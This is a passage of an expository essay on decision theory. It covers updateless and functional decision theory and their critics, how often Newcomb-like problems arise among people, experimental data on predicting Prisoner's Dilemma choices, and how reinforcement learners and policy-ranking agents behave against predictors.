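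A causalist could instead blame the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying the agents would be fine in a different situation. He grants that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it, but he offers one that can. His "cohesive decision theory" ranks every comprehensive strategy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to each decision problem the agent might face, by its expected utility under her initial credences. She should then do whatever the best strategy prescribes. She doesn't need willpower or an earlier promise, and what she has learned still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence.

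According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must choose a decision rule, or policy, instead of a single act, and must evaluate it without conditioning on her observations. Choosing a policy isn't enough by itself. If she compared policies in the city on the assumption that the driver has already rescued her, refusing to pay would still come out $1,000 ahead. Theories that make both changes are called "updateless". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that choosing a policy this way can only help, because one available policy is to act exactly as an agent who conditions on her observations would.

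### The case against judging policies

This last argument measures success from before the agent learned anything, and critics ask why she should still care about that measure. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane and objects, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Among people who face the same choice, those who pay do far better. Those who would refuse do better only if we also count the blackmail they avoid. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

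He also thinks a better way to design agents who resist blackmail is to change what they care about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that having them would make him miserable. He still values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. This is a serious problem for FDT, but less so for the view that each agent should choose the best policy for herself, because the father's decision isn't part of the son's policy and the son's policy had no influence on it.

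Schwarz raises a broader difficulty in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, using a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The opaque box in this problem contains $1,000,000 only if a demon has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. With perfect predictors, an agent disposed to one-box in the original gets $999,000 more there than a two-boxer would, but $1,000,000 less in the Revenge. If the agent is equally likely to face either problem, two-boxing in the original is the better disposition.

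Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, which excludes the Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to consider the Revenge less fair than the original, since each demon rewards a disposition. Meacham's theory doesn't need to distinguish fair problems from unfair ones, because a comprehensive strategy covers both problems and the agent can weight them by how likely she initially thought each was. But the theory's advice then depends on her initial credences, and it is unclear which credences to use. Meacham thinks the first credences a person ever had are an arbitrary choice, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence.

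The most extreme counterexample is Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who will never meet anyone again must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor, which erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because it predicted she would take the right-hand box. Under FDT, she should take the left-hand box. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows the exact outcome of each act should choose the act with the best one.

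Taking the left-hand box saves $100 almost every time, so in advance it is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to her. Abram Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all outcomes. Another commenter points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box, the real agent can take that box when it is empty and still avoid it when it holds a bomb. But if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the conflict remains. Demski's reply explains why someone would want the policy beforehand, which most causalists already accept, but it gives someone who doesn't already judge acts by policies little reason to carry it out.

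MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, using CDT for both. On his view, the traveller should become someone who pays, even though paying is the wrong act. If she acquires the disposition before she meets the driver, she gets her ride just as an FDT agent does. The two views still differ when the forecast has already been made, because a disposition acquired afterwards cannot influence it.

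They can also differ about situations that nobody anticipated. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post from July 2026, recommends a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. The post argues that MacAskill's approach fails in a version of counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin could only have landed tails, no disposition she adopts can earn her anything on heads. An updateless agent would still pay, because she evaluates the policy as if she were still in a position where heads seemed possible. But as *Embedded Agency* points out, this makes sense only if her earlier self could have foreseen every situation she might face.

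## How often do people and learning programs meet such environments?

People study each other's faces every day, as the driver does when the traveller promises to pay. Nate Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that this makes most human decisions involving other people Newcomb-like. People form first impressions almost instantly, read expressions that nobody fully controls, and get to know each other before they become roommates or do business. In his view, a Newcomb-like problem arises whenever information about what someone will decide leaks into the environment and others use it. The information can be unreliable, as long as it would have been different if the person had been going to choose differently.

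### The shy candidate

Soares's clearest example is a job interview. A candidate comes across as either confident or shy, which determines whether the interviewer is inclined to hire her. She then acts either boldly or timidly. The job is worth $100,000 to her. If she is shy and acts boldly, she gets laughed at, which costs her $10.

| | She came across as confident | She came across as shy |
|---|---|---|
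| Act boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Act timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Candidates come across as confident if they know they will be bold, and as shy if they know they will be timid.

Let p be her credence that she came across as shy. Under CDT, acting timidly is worth $10 × p more than acting boldly, so she should be timid unless she is certain that she seemed confident. EDT compares the acts using q, the probability that her demeanour matched how she acts. Boldness is then the better choice when

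100,000q − 10(1 − q) > 100,000(1 − q),

or q > 0.500025. Almost any correlation between demeanour and behaviour is enough for the two theories to disagree.

Soares grants that a CDT agent who knew about the interview in advance would commit herself to being bold. Even an ordinary resolution might be enough. If she is 99% sure that she came across as confident, she gains only 10 cents by switching to timidity, so a slight dislike of breaking resolutions would make CDT recommend boldness. The traveller in the city would save $1,000 by changing her mind, which is a much stronger temptation. Soares thinks people usually handle such situations well because they care about honour, fairness and being nice, and these values change the payoffs.

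### What has to leak

Boldness benefits a candidate only if her demeanour changes when her decision does, so a correlation between how people look and how they act isn't enough to support Soares's advice. Suppose some candidates look shy because of a lifelong temperament that also tends to make them timid. Interviewers could predict timidity from looks just as well as before. But a shy candidate who resolved to be bold would still look shy, and she would lose $10. Her temperament would work like the gene in the chewing-gum case.

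People can also reconsider after someone has read them. A traveller might sincerely intend to pay, reach the city, and then hear a new argument for keeping her money. Changing her mind at that point can't alter what the driver saw in her face. If he reads intentions correctly 80% of the time and 90% of travellers do what they intended, he predicts their behaviour correctly

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

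of the time. That is still far above the threshold of 0.5003 for the hitchhiker case. But he will be wrong 80% of the time about a traveller who always reconsiders once she is safe and doesn't foresee it.

Some of Soares's other examples don't set CDT against EDT. When he worked at Google, he sometimes needed several team leads to approve a project, and he tailored his pitch to what he expected would appeal to each of them. Each team lead heard the pitch before deciding, so the decision gave the team lead no further evidence about it. This is closer to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where CDT and EDT agree and only a theory that judges whole policies might differ. Soares also describes two acquaintances who can't keep jobs because they are unreliable and can't hide it. If their unreliable behaviour is what gets them fired, CDT already gives them a reason to change it.

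### Rare cases and narrow definitions

The philosopher R. A. Briggs takes nearly the opposite view from Soares. In the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, Briggs argues that cases in which the decision rules disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing other parts of how the problem is described, without settling which rule is correct. The interview seems to be such a case. If we describe the candidate's options as ways of preparing for the interview instead of ways of behaving in it, she should prepare to be bold under both CDT and EDT.

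Bermúdez goes further and denies that the realistic cases are Newcomb problems at all. Gallow finds this surprising and attributes much of the disagreement to philosophers' differing definitions of a Newcomb problem. James Joyce's definition excludes anyone who thinks her choice may be unpredictable. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the agent should regard her choice as causing the prediction, so on their view CDT and EDT agree even in the original story. Gallow also points out that Bermúdez's argument closely resembles the tickle defence, which Eells offered to defend EDT, not to deny that Newcomb problems exist.

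It may also be easier to create a Newcomb problem than to build a predictor, because the agent may only need to believe that there is one. Gallow notes that Calvinists face a Newcomb problem each time they are tempted, even if their theology is false, because they believe it. Schwarz makes the same point about Newcomb's original problem in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, against Ahmed, who accepts only versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma as realistic. In the full version of Schwarz's two-day game, a player has just swallowed a pill that is supposed to block new memories for a few minutes. The host offers her a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box containing either $1,000 or nothing, and her winnings go to her favourite charity. He says that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that he put in the $1,000 only if she took one box then. She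 has seen him correctly predict other people's choices, although those people may be paid actors.

Schwarz thinks that many players would be more than 80% confident that the host was telling the truth. Suppose a player is 80% confident, thinks that 90% of people choose the same way on both days, and believes that if the host is lying, her choice is unrelated to what is in the box. Taking one box instead of two then raises her probability that the $1,000 is there by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With these prizes, EDT requires a difference of only 0.01 to recommend taking one box. The host therefore doesn't need a real pill or a real forecast, as long as the player trusts him.

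### How well do strangers read each other?

Psychologists have tested how well people can predict a stranger's choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma after a conversation. In the best-known experiment, which Frank, Gilovich and Regan published in 1993, participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play the game with each other. The 99 participants could make promises, but nothing enforced those promises. They predicted each other's choices more accurately than chance.

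Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this result with replications by Jeannette Brosig and by Reed and colleagues, and with three studies of their own. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds that the player predicts cooperation when the partner defects. Guessing at random gives a ratio of 1. If R is the probability of a correct prediction, and it is the same for cooperators and defectors, the odds ratio is (R / (1 − R))², which lets us convert their results into rough accuracies.

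| Study | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) | 62% |
| First new study | 25 minutes, groups of three or four | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) | 49% |
| Second new study | 30 minutes, groups of three | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) | 60% |
| Third new study | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of two or three | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) | 67% |
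| All six studies | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) | 60% |

The interval for the six studies combined corresponds to accuracies between 54% and 65%. The studies differ more than chance would explain, so 60% is an average over quite different results. The analysis leaves out players who openly promised to defect, whose partners always predicted their choices correctly.

These experiments let players discuss the game, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to pretend otherwise. The results therefore also give a rough measure of how well people detect lies, as Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) point out in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*. In their own experiment, 105 students made small talk in groups of three for ten minutes, without knowing that a game would follow. Each student then decided, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it away, in which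 case the experimenters doubled it. Afterwards the students guessed how the others had treated them, and earned $1 for each correct guess. They got 109 of 206 guesses right, compared with about 108 expected by chance.

Overall accuracy can be misleading in such experiments. About 66% of the students' decisions were cooperative, so someone who always guessed "cooperate" would have been right that often. But the guess would be the same for cooperators and defectors, so a player's choice would be no evidence about it.

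The students may have produced a null result because they had no plan to give away while they were talking, and their characters alone revealed too little. That would support the objection that the leaked information must vary with the choice. But Manson and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people had some success at predicting choices in an unannounced game, although in one of them only people with high general trust succeeded. Their own students also chose before they guessed, and 87% of the guesses matched the guesser's own choice, so the students may have ignored whatever they had noticed about each other.

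Evolution may also have kept people's accuracy at reading each other low. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* discusses a possible arms race between the ability to read other people and the ability to manipulate them, which could end in a standoff.

### Is 60% accuracy enough?

An accuracy of 60% is enough in some of the standard cases but not in others.

| Case | Accuracy or matching rate needed | Is 60% enough? |
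|---|---|---|
| Job interview | 50.0025% | Yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 50.03% | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, usual prizes | 50.05% | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, small prize a tenth of the large one | 55% | Yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 75% | No |
| Token trade | 75% | No |

The payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are the dollar amounts that Frank, Gilovich and Regan used. Even if a player's partner always copied the choice he expected from her, their choices would match only about 60% of the time, so she would still defect under EDT. The same accuracy is enough to favour paying a driver when the stakes are very unequal. If he is right 60% of the time about travellers with either policy, paying is worth 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400, and refusing is worth 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000.

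However, the experiments measured how well guesses matched choices across a whole group of players. If a player's partner reads only her intention, and she already knows what she intends, her choice may give her no further evidence about his guess. The comparison of policies in the desert doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that the driver would notice a change of policy. The experiments didn't test this assumption, because nobody changed a player's policy to see whether the guesses changed too.

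Soares is right that people constantly act on forecasts of one another, and these forecasts can be accurate enough to matter when the stakes are lopsided. But in many of the encounters he describes, the choice has ordinary effects on the person's reputation, the person learns the forecast before choosing, or the forecast depends more on the person's character than on the decision. Nobody has measured how many encounters remain once we exclude these.

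### Programs that learn from rewards

A program can face a Newcomb-like environment without having any theory of choice. Bell and colleagues placed value-based learners in their policy-dependent environments. Such a learner estimates the average reward for each act and revises the estimate whenever it tries that act. It mostly picks the act with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others.

A learning program that estimates each act's reward and occasionally experiments can provably settle only on a ratifiable policy, as long as its estimates become accurate and it increasingly picks whichever act looks best. If it settled on any other policy, its experiments would reveal an act with a higher reward, and it would switch to that act.

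In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that one-boxes 90% of the time also finds the opaque box full 90% of the time, so it gets an average of 9 units when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both. It therefore starts two-boxing more often. This lowers both averages, but two-boxing stays 5 units ahead. The learner's overall average falls from 9.5 units per round to 5.

The learner's choice depends on what the predictor can foresee. Against a predictor that knows only the learner's probabilities, it learns to take both boxes, as CDT recommends. If the predictor instead forecasts each act with 99% accuracy, the learner's average rewards match the expected values that EDT assigns in the original problem, so the same learning rule leads it to take one box. A learner that stops experimenting can also keep one-boxing against the first predictor, because it never finds out what two-boxing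 would have paid.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always picks the act with the highest estimated reward, apart from a shrinking share of random experiments, can't do this. A softmax agent, which chooses acts with probabilities that rise with their estimated rewards and gradually becomes more decisive, can learn to mix. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-act problem in which even a softmax agent almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy there is to choose each act a third of the time, and whenever the agent gets close to that policy, the rewards move it away again.

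In one experiment, softmax agents played a version of Death in Damascus in which a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 units instead of none. If p is the probability of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p and Damascus is worth 10p. These are equal when p is 2/3, which is also the best policy. Over many thousands of simulated runs, the agents reliably found this policy if they became decisive slowly enough.

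The learners did worse at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the learner. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and scores 0. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which gives an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3, the lowest of any policy. In the simulations, both kinds of learner kept drifting from one move to another, and one kind did so in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these learners never settle.

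They expect such environments to be common where AI systems deal with people or other programs. For instance, someone may skip a cat video she would like to watch because she knows her recommendations would soon be full of them. But they think most real environments are only partly like this. A self-driving car's surroundings respond mainly to what the car does. Where other drivers have learnt from its past behaviour, its policy affects them through ordinary causes, and a program that tracked those delayed effects could account for them.

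### Programs that rank whole policies

A learner can avoid two-boxing by estimating the reward for each policy instead of each act. Bell and colleagues report that such learners usually end up with the best of the policies they consider.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that ranks policies. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to uncertainty in which an agent can consider a set of possible environments without assigning probabilities to them, and picks the policy with the best expected result in the worst of them. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. A predictor reads the agent's policy, and its accuracy, α, ranges from 0.5 to 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing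 with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy is therefore worth

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p).

Raising p increases this value when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The original problem has the same threshold when the small prize is a tenth of the large one. In the simulations, the agent took both boxes below this accuracy and one box above it. At an accuracy of 0.75, one-boxing earns an average of $7.50 and two-boxing earns $3.50. With a perfect predictor, the agent earns $10, but a value-based learner that settled on two-boxing would earn $1.

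This shows that a program can choose well against a predictor of its policy, but not that it can learn to do so. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had only one environment to consider, so the worst-case rule reduced to ordinary expected value. The agent took one box because it compared whole policies, and a simpler program that compared them would have made the same choice. The simulation also gave the environment direct access to the agent's policy, which few real predictors would have.

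### Why a program is easier to predict than a person

Anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it on the input it is about to receive and see what it will do. If the program uses random numbers they can't reproduce, they can still estimate the probability of each choice by running it many times. With a thousand independent runs, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

A psychologist can't reset a person to the state she was in before she heard a question, and if he asks her again, she remembers her first answer. The participants in these experiments based their predictions on at most half an hour of conversation, and were right about 60% of the time. A predictor that had the code of a simple program could be right every time.

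This advantage depends on access that an outsider may not have. The predictor needs the program's exact input, including anything stored from earlier interactions, and enough computing power to finish before the program acts. The program's owner can keep the code secret or have the program draw random numbers from a physical source. Without a copy to run, an outsider has to study the program's past choices, much as they would a person's.
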